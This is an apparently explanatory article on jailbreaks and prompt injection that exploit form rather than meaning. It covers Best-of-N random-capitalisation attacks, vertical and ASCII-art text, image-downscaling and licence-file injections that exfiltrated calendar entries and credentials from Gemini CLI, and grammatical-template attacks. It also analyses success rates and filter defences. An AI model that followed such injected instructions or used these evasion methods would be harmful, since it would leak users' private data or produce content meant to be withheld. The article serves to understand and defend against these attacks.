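# Prompt formatting and hidden-image attacks that get language models to reveal sensitive data

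## What these attacks are and what they can reveal

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models, as do agents, which can also act through tools such as e-mail, a calendar or a command line. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add filters, separate programs or models that block some inputs or outputs. A formatting attack gets past these protections more through the form of an input than through its meaning. The attacker may write a run-on sentence, capitalize letters at random, insert invisible characters, or prepare an image whose text appears only after software shrinks it.

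These attacks have two different outcomes, which news reports often conflate. A model may give an answer it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a drug, or a system may disclose private data. A chatbot can give the drug instructions without access to anyone's files, and an assistant can leak a calendar without writing anything objectionable.

### The path of a request

Suppose an employee uploads a photograph of a restaurant menu to her company's AI assistant and asks which dishes are vegetarian. The assistant can also read her calendar. The application around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, her question, the photograph, and any files, e-mails or web pages it retrieves for the task.

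Software then converts all this into a form the model can take. It often downscales large photographs, reducing them to fewer pixels. It splits text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able", though the splits vary by model. An input filter may run before or after this conversion. The order matters because a filter that runs first checks the full-size photograph but not the smaller copy the model receives.

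The model takes the whole prompt as one sequence and gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" gets a higher logit than "Rome". A token's probability is *e* raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. The application picks a token and adds it to the sequence, and the model then scores the next position.

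Alignment training changes the same scores. It comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If someone asks for a cruel message to send to a classmate, the training should make the logit of "Sorry" higher than that of "Sure". *Logit-Gap Steering*, a blog post by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, stresses that this makes a harmful answer less likely but still possible.

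An output filter may then check the answer. If the output calls for a tool (to look up Friday's appointments, for example), the application runs the tool, sometimes after asking the user, then adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. Finally, the interface displays some or all of this.

At several of these points, a person, a check and the model can receive different versions of the same material. Two demonstrations from the summer of 2025 relied on this difference to attack Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent for programmers. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits hid instructions in a picture. Tracebit, another security company, hid instructions deep inside a software licence and used them to get a disguised command past the user.

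| Material | What the person sees | What a check examines | What the model or computer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits' picture | The full-size picture, with no readable instructions | The full-size picture, if a filter runs before downscaling | A smaller picture with readable instructions |
| Tracebit's licence file | A familiar licence that few engineers read past the first words | Nothing, in the case described | The entire file, instructions included |
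| Tracebit's command | A routine text search | The name of the search program, which the user has already approved | The search, followed by a second command that sends data out |

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its alignment training taught it to refuse. The attacker is the user who types the input, and she obtains text from the model. For example, suppose a model has been trained never to give away the ending of a detective novel, and a reader gets the murderer's name by asking for it as a lullaby.

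In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, file or image, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate adds hidden text that tells the model to approve him for interview, and the model treats the text as an instruction. The recruiter is the victim, and the candidate never needs direct access to the system.

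Data exfiltration is the transfer of private data out of a system to someone not entitled to it. Prompt injection can cause exfiltration but doesn't always. The candidate with the doctored CV, for example, wanted an interview and took no data. But if a recipe page contained an instruction to e-mail the reader's shopping list to the page's owner, and an assistant followed it while summarising the recipe, that would be exfiltration through prompt injection.

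People in the field disagree about what these terms mean. Simon Willison, the researcher who coined "prompt injection", complained in his blog post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison, 2024) that others kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two attacks by their target. Jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside a model, while prompt injection targets an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. If nobody joins the two, Willison does not count the attack as prompt injection. His definition of prompt injection is a little wider than the one above, since the untrusted text may also come from the user.

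Two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's top ten for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection. Pillar Security, in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, accepts that this has some logic, because both kinds of attack use crafted inputs, but warns that it can hide differences that matter when choosing a defence. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, includes the attacker's goals in its taxonomy. According to Cisco's summary, the taxonomy classes seeking harmful output as a "misuse violation" and lists data extraction separately, as a technique.

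Some cases fit neither term well. Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that an attack he had written about was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the malicious website. The problem was in the environment the agent had access to, and he settled on the name "confused environment attack".

### Three kinds of sensitive output

"Sensitive information" from a language model can mean at least three things, and they come from different places.

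Some of the data these attacks can reveal is memorised training data. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, some of it personal, and can reproduce parts of it. *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, the Slovenian version of Guo's report for MIT Technology Review, describes an Israeli software engineer who got a WhatsApp message from a stranger wanting help with a payment app. Without any attack, Gemini had given out the engineer's private number as the app's customer service number. Experts think the most likely cause of such cases is personal data in the training material, though they find the exact mechanism harder to establish. When Guo asked Gemini for the app's customer service number, it gave her a different company's number, so an answer may contain a real number but misidentify its owner.

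A second source of sensitive data is the current context and the accounts connected to it, such as an uploaded contract, the user's calendar or access keys on her laptop. The model does not need to have memorised this data, because the application supplies it or a tool can fetch it. Trail of Bits extracted entries from a Google Calendar, and Tracebit extracted environment variables, which are settings on a programmer's machine that may include passwords or keys.

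Sensitive data also leaks without an attacker or unusual formatting. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026), the security firm Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations publicly accessible on the code-hosting site GitHub, including screenshots of a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were meant to show reviewers that a fix worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, and coding agents work from the command line, so some of them posted the screenshots in public repositories.

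Requests can also leak on their way to a model, since they may pass through several intermediaries that can each read the text. The Techno-Science article *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* describes an experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore sent AI services nearly two million requests containing invented, traceable secrets. He and his colleagues found signs of breaches at three or more companies that host models, and in several cases strangers tried the planted credentials within hours. A defence against jailbreaks would not prevent this kind of leak.

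Attacks can also reveal dangerous information that alignment training taught the model to withhold, such as how to make a weapon. The harm comes from what a reader might do with the information, rather than from exposing someone's data or account. A single attack can involve more than one category. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to recite personal details from its training data that it would normally refuse to give.

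### The press account of August 2025

The widely copied CSO Online article *LLMs easily exploited using run-on sentences, bad grammar, image scaling* (August 2025) blurred these distinctions by combining Unit 42's work, the Trail of Bits images and the Tracebit flaw in one story. It opened with vulnerabilities that "dupe models into revealing sensitive information", then claimed that long, unpunctuated prompts could get models to reveal such information.

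The research on run-on sentences does not show models revealing private records. Unit 42's post discusses harmful requests and "toxic or harmful content", not private data. The study behind it, *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025), measured whether models complied with harmful requests from public test collections. The models gave up material they should have withheld from everyone, and none of it came from customer files or calendars.

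In *Grammatical errors make prompt injections more likely*, heise online presented the finding as prompt injection, although the user types the run-on sentence. The article then turned to a flaw in Perplexity's Comet browser that could expose e-mail addresses and one-time passwords, and a quick reader would take the two for one problem. The Register was more accurate. Its passage excerpted in Slashdot's *One Long Sentence is All It Takes To Make LLMs Misbehave* describes the outcome as a "toxic" or otherwise forbidden response.

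CSO Online correctly reported that private data left the machine in the other two demonstrations. CyberScoop reported that a listening server picked up the user's credentials in the Tracebit case. But CSO Online left out details that readers need to judge the risk. Trail of Bits had connected Gemini CLI to the automation service Zapier in a default configuration that approved every tool call without asking the user, and Google had already released a fix for the Tracebit flaw on 25 July 2025.

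A company that believed the opening paragraphs might buy a filter against run-on sentences to protect its customer records, but a rule that the assistant must ask before sending anything out would protect them better. A run-on prompt could quite possibly also weaken a model's refusal to disclose private data in its context, but Li and Liu's tests with harmful requests do not settle whether it does.

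### How to read an attack success rate

CSO Online also repeated a reported success rate of 80% to 100% with a single prompt. In the version of Li and Liu's paper accepted at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, a single suffix (a short string added after the request) succeeds on 14% to 69% of requests in the AdvBench collection, depending on the model, even when the better of two variants is used each time. Interpreting either figure requires knowing what the researchers counted.

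An attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success. A lax definition might count any reply that isn't a refusal, even one that begins "Certainly" but then describes a cupcake and reveals nothing to the attacker. Li and Liu's later version counts a reply only if it complies and stays on topic, as judged by another language model.

The number of attempts can change a result more than the choice of attack. On one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Li and Liu's better single suffix succeeded on 33.5% of requests. When they tried eight suffixes and counted a request as broken if any of them worked, the rate was 95.0%. Futurism reported that random capitals and misspellings fooled a group of models, including GPT-4o, 52% of the time after 10,000 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, then 1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.52, and *p* would be roughly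 one in 13,600. Twenty attempts would then succeed about 0.15% of the time. This is only a guide to scale, because real requests differ in difficulty and some will break much sooner than others. Still, a service that suspends an account after twenty refusals has much less to fear from this attack than one that allows unlimited scripted attempts.

Success rates also depend on the target model. Li and Liu's eight suffixes for the Qwen family succeeded on 95.2% of requests to its half-billion-parameter model and 37.9% of requests to the 72-billion-parameter one. These results are for models without the filters that a deployed service may add. A rate from 2024 is also weak evidence about a model released two years later.

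Trail of Bits and Tracebit each showed an attack working in a particular configuration, but neither published rates of this kind. Tracebit called the silent outcome likely, "though of course not certain". The demonstrations establish that private data could leave by that route, but not how often an ordinary user would have lost any.

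## Random capitals, misspellings and text set in columns

People can easily read misspelled or oddly laid-out text. Language models can handle much of it too, but the spelling and layout change their input more than a reader would guess.

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, works from a fixed vocabulary. "Umbrella" is common enough that many models have a single token for it. "uMbReLLa" is too rare, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces, perhaps "u", "Mb", "Re", "LL" and "a". Swapping two letters has a similar effect, and the tokenizer might split "umbrlela" into "umb", "r" and "lela". If someone writes the word vertically, one letter to a line, the tokenizer produces roughly one token for each letter and each line break.

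The model then has to infer from the pieces that the text is about an umbrella. It often can, because its training text contained plenty of typos and headlines in capitals. A simple filter that searches for the exact word misses all three versions. Protection can therefore fail because the filter doesn't recognise the word, or because the model does and gives an answer it should have refused.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

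*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits models' sensitivity to small changes in how a prompt is written and requires no knowledge of a model's internals. A program takes one harmful request, changes its capitals, letter order and characters at random, and sends it to the model. If the model refuses, the program makes new random changes and tries again, until it gets a harmful reply or reaches a limit of N attempts.

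"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested random capitals and misspellings on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test collection, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. An attempt counted as a success if the reply gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. People checked every reply that the automatic grader flagged. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once in plain text worked on 0.6% of requests for Claude and none for Gemini. Futurism reported a figure of 52% for a group of models, which the paper gives as the minimum across them, not the average.

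Most of these successes took far fewer than 10,000 attempts. With 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% of those to GPT-4o, where the 100 attempts cost about $9. Special defences helped only partly. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests to a small Llama model and 52% of those to a related model hardened with "circuit breakers", a training method meant to interrupt harmful output from inside the model.

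The researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter because an attacker would do the same, so the failures reflect the model alone. The tests measured only forbidden answers and involved no private data.

With 500 attempts each, requests with added noise succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same requests repeated unchanged, depending on the model. Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in the changes that worked. When they reused a noisy prompt that had succeeded once, it worked again only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. They hypothesize that noise makes the model's possible replies more varied, so a harmful one turns up sooner.

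### How small chances add up

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the formula for independent attempts used earlier gives about a 10% chance of at least one success within ten attempts, 63% within a hundred and more than 99% within 500. A 99% refusal rate therefore offers little protection against someone who can run a script for an afternoon.

On real test sets, repeated attempts succeed on fewer requests than independent attempts would. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, reran the noise attack on several open models. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, 4.28% of individual attempts succeeded. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts per request should succeed at least once on nearly 99% of requests, but the actual attempts did so on 62%.

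The average success rate hides large differences between requests. If half the requests in a collection succeed 1% of the time and the other half once in 100,000 attempts, an attacker who tries each request 1,000 times will succeed on about half of them, and 10,000 tries each will raise that only to about 55%. A long run of failures suggests that a request is one of the hard ones, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than average. Requests that are hard on one model also tend to be hard on others. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts they took, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

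Attempts can depend on one another in other ways. Replies to the same noisy prompt resemble each other more than replies to different ones. If the attacker repeats an identical prompt to a model that always picks its most probable token, the repeats may amount to a single attempt. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own test of a different, fixed prompt, where a hundred supposed attempts were copies of one. On a live service, the operator may also change the model partway through the attempts.

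Hughes and colleagues summarised the slower growth with a power law,

−log(ASR) = *a* × N^(−*b*),

where ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The left side shrinks towards zero as success approaches 100%. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, imply that *b* is about 0.28, and a curve through them passes through roughly 62% at 1,000. If every request had shared the same chance, by contrast, 41% at 100 attempts would have meant more than 99% at 1,000.

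Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential change for each request can produce a power law on average. In the Best-of-N data, each request followed the formula for independent attempts, so the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as attempts increased. The average over requests followed a power law because enough of them had extremely small chances of success, and these dominated the average once the easier requests had succeeded. One Llama model was an exception. Every request to it succeeded within the allotted attempts, so no very hard requests remained to slow the average, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

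Testers can use this to estimate the risk from many attempts after making only a few. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a distribution to individual requests' chances of success. In their model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many very hard requests there are. If α is 0.4 and 60% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts, about 24% should still not have succeeded after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

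In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the power law is not exact. In his model the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts, so a law fitted to early attempts would underestimate later success. Consistent with this, the original paper's forecasts were too low for the models that eventually broke most often. However, his evidence comes from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most experiments he added noise to the numbers that represent tokens inside the language model, which an outside user cannot do. He reports that the structure of his model also holds for noise in the characters.

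### Noise on later models

In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS 2025, Hughes and colleagues say the attack also circumvents OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues tested small open models and got results similar to the early ones. When they tried each request a hundred times with random changes to the text, the attack succeeded for 89% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 92% on Qwen2.5 7B and 62% on Gemma. Sending Llama each request a hundred times unchanged succeeded for 52%. Another language model graded the replies, and some of the replies it counted as successes only restated the task.

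On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that noise did worse than a rival attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer relying on a benchmark that allows one attempt would therefore worry about the wrong attack. Results also depend on how replies are scored. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) covers repeated attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three older models, and reports that counting every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success gives higher success rates than having a language model judge the content. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), changing the evaluation procedure moved the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

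The same study raises a doubt about repeated sampling in general. Extra attempts may reveal answers the model usually suppresses, or they may only produce more incoherent text, some of which the grader mistakes for successes. An informal manual review put true success at 42% in the study's setting, which suggests that suppression plays some part, but the question remains open.

Attackers can also use noise to try to extract memorised text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) used the Best-of-N jailbreak on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 as a step in testing whether models reproduce books from their training data, though published books are not private records.

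These later results suggest that Best-of-N's success is not limited to 2024 models, though most of the tests again left out the filters and usage limits that a current flagship service may have.

### Filters and normalised text

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter by putting LlamaGuard-3-8B, a model trained to classify harmful text, in front of Llama 3.1 8B. With a hundred noisy attempts per request, attackers got harmful answers to 16 of 100 requests, down from 89 without the filter. The filter let at least one noisy version through for 53 requests, but the model still gave no harmful answer to many of those.

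An obvious repair is to normalise the text, converting it to a standard form before anything checks it. The researchers replaced unusual character variants with standard ones, made everything lower case and reduced runs of spaces. They hoped this would reduce the hundred noisy versions of a request to one or a few, leaving the attacker with few chances to fool the filter. However, no versions merged, because each contained enough scrambling or altered characters to remain distinct. Lower case turns "uMbReLLa" back into "umbrella", for example, but does not fix "umbrlela". With this clean-up in place, a different classifier, WildGuard, let noisy versions of 93 requests through.

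Adding noise to requests rarely got them past SAGE, a defence that instructs the model to judge a request before answering it. With a hundred attempts, noise succeeded on 3 of 100 requests on Llama and none on the other two small models. A different attack in the same study got past SAGE much more often.

The researchers did not measure how normalising text affects legitimate users. Converting text to lower case turns "US" into "us" and breaks passwords and much program code, while collapsing spaces removes the indentation that Python programs depend on. A spelling corrector could undo more of the scrambling, but it would also wrongly change surnames, drug names and dialect.

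The software can avoid some of this damage by normalising only a copy for the filter and giving the model the original. The filter should then read the original too, because otherwise it never checks the text the model receives. Checking both would probably cause more false alarms, so a developer would want to test it on ordinary traffic first.

### Words written vertically

Layout can mislead a model even when the letters stay the same. In *Vulnerability of LLMs to Vertically Aligned Text Manipulations*, presented at the ACL conference, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on text in which a few important words were written down the page instead of across it. Four of the models were from OpenAI, and eight were open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

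Each model had to sort texts into two classes. Two tasks asked whether a film review was positive or negative. The others asked whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a passage answered a question, and whether an online comment was toxic. GPT-4o-mini chose which words to set in columns: two per text in the grammar task and four in the others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) state in their preprint that they used 100 texts per task, divided evenly between the classes, so guessing would score about 50%.

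| Task | GPT-4o, normal text | GPT-4o, some words vertical | Llama 3.1 70B, normal text | Llama 3.1 70B, some words vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 95% | 68% | 96% | 66% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 90% | 65% | 92% | 63% |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 87% | 47% | 84% | 50% |
| Question and answer (QNLI) | 90% | 70% | 84% | 66% |
| Toxic comments (Jigsaw) | 91% | 60% | 87% | 62% |

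The other models' accuracy fell by similar amounts, and GPT-4o did little better than the much older GPT-3.5. Accuracy fell least on the question task, probably because the remaining words still gave clues about whether the passage contained an answer.

For moderation, the type of error matters more than the total number. The share of toxic comments that the model caught fell from 86% to 28%, while it wrongly flagged even fewer harmless comments, so monitoring only false alarms would not reveal the problem.

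In this study the model served as the filter, and it failed on words written vertically. The direct result is that an abusive comment gets published. Li and colleagues did not test whether vertical words get a chatbot to answer forbidden questions, and they leave text generation for later work.

They offer two explanations, both based on Llama 3.1 8B. The first is that writing a word vertically splits it into more tokens. The word "vertical" is one token when written across and 15 when written down, which matches its eight letters and the seven breaks between them. The second is weaker attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs how strongly each token bears on the others. In a sentence about an actor who looks "miserable", the model strongly linked that word to the label "negative", but the link to the separate pieces was weak when the letters ran down the page. The same happened with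 "idiot" and the label "toxic".

The token count is solid, but the attention comparison rests on a couple of example sentences and shows a pattern that accompanies the error, which may or may not cause it. The attempted remedies are more informative. Asking the models to think step by step mostly changed accuracy by about three percentage points or less in either direction. Three worked examples in the prompt, each showing how to reassemble the vertical words before judging the text, brought GPT-4 and GPT-4o close to their normal accuracy on the two film-review tasks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini improved less. The stronger models could evidently still reassemble the split words and recover their meaning when prompted to look for them.

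Examples leave the user's text unchanged, but someone must write them for every task, and an attacker can switch to a layout they don't cover. Software could instead detect vertical words and rewrite them horizontally. This would work fairly well in a filter for abusive comments, but it would ruin sums set out in columns, acrostic poems and word puzzles, which people might reasonably give a chatbot.

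### Words drawn from characters

ArtPrompt, an attack published in 2024, replaces a sensitive word with ASCII art, a picture made of ordinary keyboard characters. The tokenizer receives rows of slashes, dashes and spaces that a person would see as large letters, so searching the text for the word finds nothing.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues tested ten harmful requests on 14 models between April and June 2025. They disguised each request in four ways: drawing it as ASCII art, converting it to Base64 (a standard encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits), splitting it into parts, and adding a string of gibberish. They call these attacks prompt injection, but they are jailbreaks in the sense used here because the user types the request.

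Average success rates ranged from 38% for gibberish to 52% for split requests, with ASCII art at 45%. These figures greatly overstate the danger, because the researchers counted every reply that wasn't a refusal, including unclear and unrelated ones. The Llama models, for example, mostly failed to read the words drawn in ASCII art and answered about something else, which counted as a success.

The separate results for ASCII art are more useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 2 9B mostly read the word, refused and explained why. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to all ten requests. The ability to read disguised words can therefore make a model more or less safe, depending on whether its refusal training carries over to words written that way. It may not, because a model can read text in many more forms than its refusal training covers. With only ten requests and manual labels, the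 comparison between models is suggestive at best.

The paper also claims that existing prompt injection detectors are ineffective against such text because they were designed for natural language. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Nguyen and colleagues sent the prompts straight to the models without a separate detector, so they recorded only failures of the models or of any protections the providers had built in.

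The researchers propose another form of normalising as a defence. Software would decode Base64, run text recognition on the drawn words, reconstruct the split requests and remove gibberish, then pass the plain result to an ordinary detector. They left building and testing it to future work, and they acknowledge that a repair made for one disguise may not work on another. Gibberish would be the hardest part to remove safely. The usual measure of gibberish is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, but harmless text can score high too. The researchers note that detectors already perform poorly on harmless text that isn't natural language. A programmer who pastes in an error log and asks what went wrong needs the strange characters left in, because the answer may depend on them.

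## Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

A sentence with normal spelling and layout can also mislead a model. If most sentences with a certain grammatical structure in the training data were about one subject, a model may infer that subject from the structure and answer accordingly, even when the words are about something else.

A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. "Where is Paris located?" and "Where was Napoleon buried?" both consist of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) describes how to find such templates with software that labels every word with its part of speech. A run of four to eight labels counts as a template if it recurs often enough. In a collection of film reviews, the researchers kept the 100 most common templates, the rarest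 of which appeared four times.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models link these templates to subject areas. The team, from MIT, Northeastern University and Meta, presented the work at NeurIPS 2025.

### How a pattern becomes a clue

The team calls a template spuriously predictive in a subject area when it is much more frequent there than in the training data as a whole. Imagine 1,000 training questions, of which 100 are about geography. One template appears in 80 of the geography questions and 10 of the others, so its frequency is 80% within geography and 9% overall. A model that predicts geography whenever the template appears will be right on 80 of the 90 training questions that use it, but wrong when someone uses the template to ask about something else, such as food.

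To find out whether a model relies on grammar or meaning, the researchers changed one and kept the other:

| Version | Question | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Where is Paris located? | – | – |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Broken |
| Nonsense | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Broken |
| Reworded | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept |

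One model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The question has no answer, so the model seems to have matched the sentence pattern of a geography question and given the usual reply.

However, the nonsense question still contains "Paris", so a person guessing its meaning might also say "France". *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) offers a similar explanation. In its experiments, models made sense of garbled text by filtering out the noise and inferring a meaning from the remaining words. Separating the two explanations requires a test that keeps "Paris" in the sentence and changes the pattern around it.

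### Training with one pattern per subject

Shaib and colleagues did this with a training set they controlled. They took facts from Wikipedia that link two names, such as Paris and France, and sorted them by relation, including country, birthplace, occupation and genre. Each relation had its own template. For countries, a training sentence might be "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording this vague for every relation because a word like "located" would have revealed the subject.

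They then trained models from the open OLMo-2 family, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 such examples. They used both the plain pretrained versions and the Instruct versions, which have also had alignment training.

In the test, each model had to supply the second name. The sentence followed either the template that training had used for that relation or one from another relation. For example, the researchers put Paris into the kind of sentence that training had reserved for genres, and still expected "France". These are the results for the Instruct models, with accuracy in the relation's own template followed by accuracy in another relation's:

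| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Nonsense | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Reworded | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Across the three model sizes and both versions, accuracy on the original wording fell by an average of 51 percentage points when the template came from another relation. Neither size nor alignment training prevented the drop. Larger Instruct models handled rewording better, as long as the new sentence still belonged to the right relation.

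One model correctly linked Catalonia to Spain in the usual template, but answered "province" in the template that training had used to state what kind of thing something is. That answer would be sensible if the template were the question, and the model had more or less learned to treat it that way. Every sentence claimed only a vague "association", so the template was the main sign of whether the answer should be a country, an occupation or a genre.

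The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to depend on grammar when its training data heavily rewards doing so. It is weaker evidence of how strong this dependence becomes with ordinary data, where words like "located" and "cuisine" also indicate the topic. The paper reports no comparison model trained on the same facts with the templates mixed across relations, which would have shown how much of the fall came from the one-to-one pairing.

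The nonsense results are weaker than the Paris example suggests. Zewe writes in MIT's news article on the study, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, that models often gave the correct answer even to complete nonsense. In the controlled test, the Instruct models did so 13% to 24% of the time, and slightly more often when the prompt used another relation's template. These correct answers probably came from the names.

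The antonym results are better evidence that grammar can outweigh meaning, since accuracy stayed at 90% or above when the wording was supposed to mean the opposite. But one antonym sentence may not have reversed the meaning. In it, the first name "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" the second. Something that lacks detachment is presumably attached, so a careful reader might give the same name as before.

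### A benchmark for finished models

Developers also need to check fully trained models. The researchers propose a benchmark for this that starts from a known training set. The tester extracts its templates, writes the four variants of each and tries them on the model. Templates that produce the right answer in their original wording count as familiar for that item, and the others count as unfamiliar.

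The scores then indicate what the model has learned. A model that relies on meaning should do well when the meaning is preserved and poorly otherwise. One that has memorised pairs of names will do well on everything, including nonsense. If a model scores highly on antonyms and nonsense in familiar templates but does much worse in unfamiliar ones, it is probably relying on the template.

Shaib and colleagues tested this on part of FlanV2, a collection of training exercises built from fixed templates. In one exercise, the model labels a tweet as positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms in place of the original wording, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% in familiar templates to 48% in unfamiliar ones, GPT-4o's from 69% to 36% and GPT-4o-mini's from 100% to 44%. In a different exercise, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy fell only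 from 84% to 81%. The researchers suspect that it had memorised the answers.

GPT-4o-mini made the same error in a harmless case. It was asked how the attitude of a tweet about a film night would *not* be labelled, and it answered "positive", the correct label for the original question. It may have followed the familiar pattern and missed the "not", or it may have treated the odd question as a mistake.

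These results support a weaker conclusion than the controlled experiment, partly because of how the benchmark sorts templates. A template counts as unfamiliar when the model has just failed with it, and rewording that instruction with synonyms will often produce another error. The researchers also dropped items that a model got right in every template. A model that handles some instructions poorly could therefore show a similar drop without linking any template to a subject. The samples also look very small, because all of GPT-4o-mini's scores on the tweets are multiples of an eighth or a ninth.

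The training data is a further obstacle with the commercial models. To show that a template misled GPT-4o because of its training, someone would have to count how often that template occurred with each subject in the data, which outsiders can't do. The researchers could confirm only that OLMo-2-7B had trained on the exercises, so they call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama-4 "speculative". They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

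### Requests in a harmless pattern

The researchers then asked whether the same habit could weaken refusals. A model learns to refuse from examples with their own typical phrasing, while other training data, such as step-by-step reasoning exercises, contains no refusals. A harmful request written in the pattern of such an exercise might therefore get an answer.

They drew 1,000 harmful requests at random from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and gave them to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. To each request they added a short text, either before or after it, based on a template from the reasoning exercises or from a set of maths problems. Without any addition, the model refused 40% of the requests. With the additions, it refused the following shares:

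| Wording of the added text | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training wording | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonyms | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Reworded | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |
| Nonsense | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |

The drop in the refusal rate from 40% to 2.5% is large, although this model did not refuse 60% of the requests even before the attack. Like the run-on sentences, the attack targets the model's tendency to refuse, and it involves no private data.

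The other rows don't fit the grammatical explanation well. Synonyms keep the template, so they should have weakened refusals about as much as the original wording did. But with synonyms before the request, the model refused 35.7% of the time, about as often as when the researchers changed the grammar. Most of the effect seems to have depended on the particular words, or on the exercise they set, which also changes the kind of text the model is supposed to produce.

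The maths results support the same conclusion. The maths problems also come from harmless training material, but adding their templates raised the refusal rate in eight of the ten conditions. The paper's summary of these results marks two of the increases with downward arrows, which makes the attack look more general than it was.

The researchers counted refusals but not harmful answers. The paper prints several replies on crimes such as smuggling and insurance fraud, so some answers were what an attacker would want, but it doesn't report how many.

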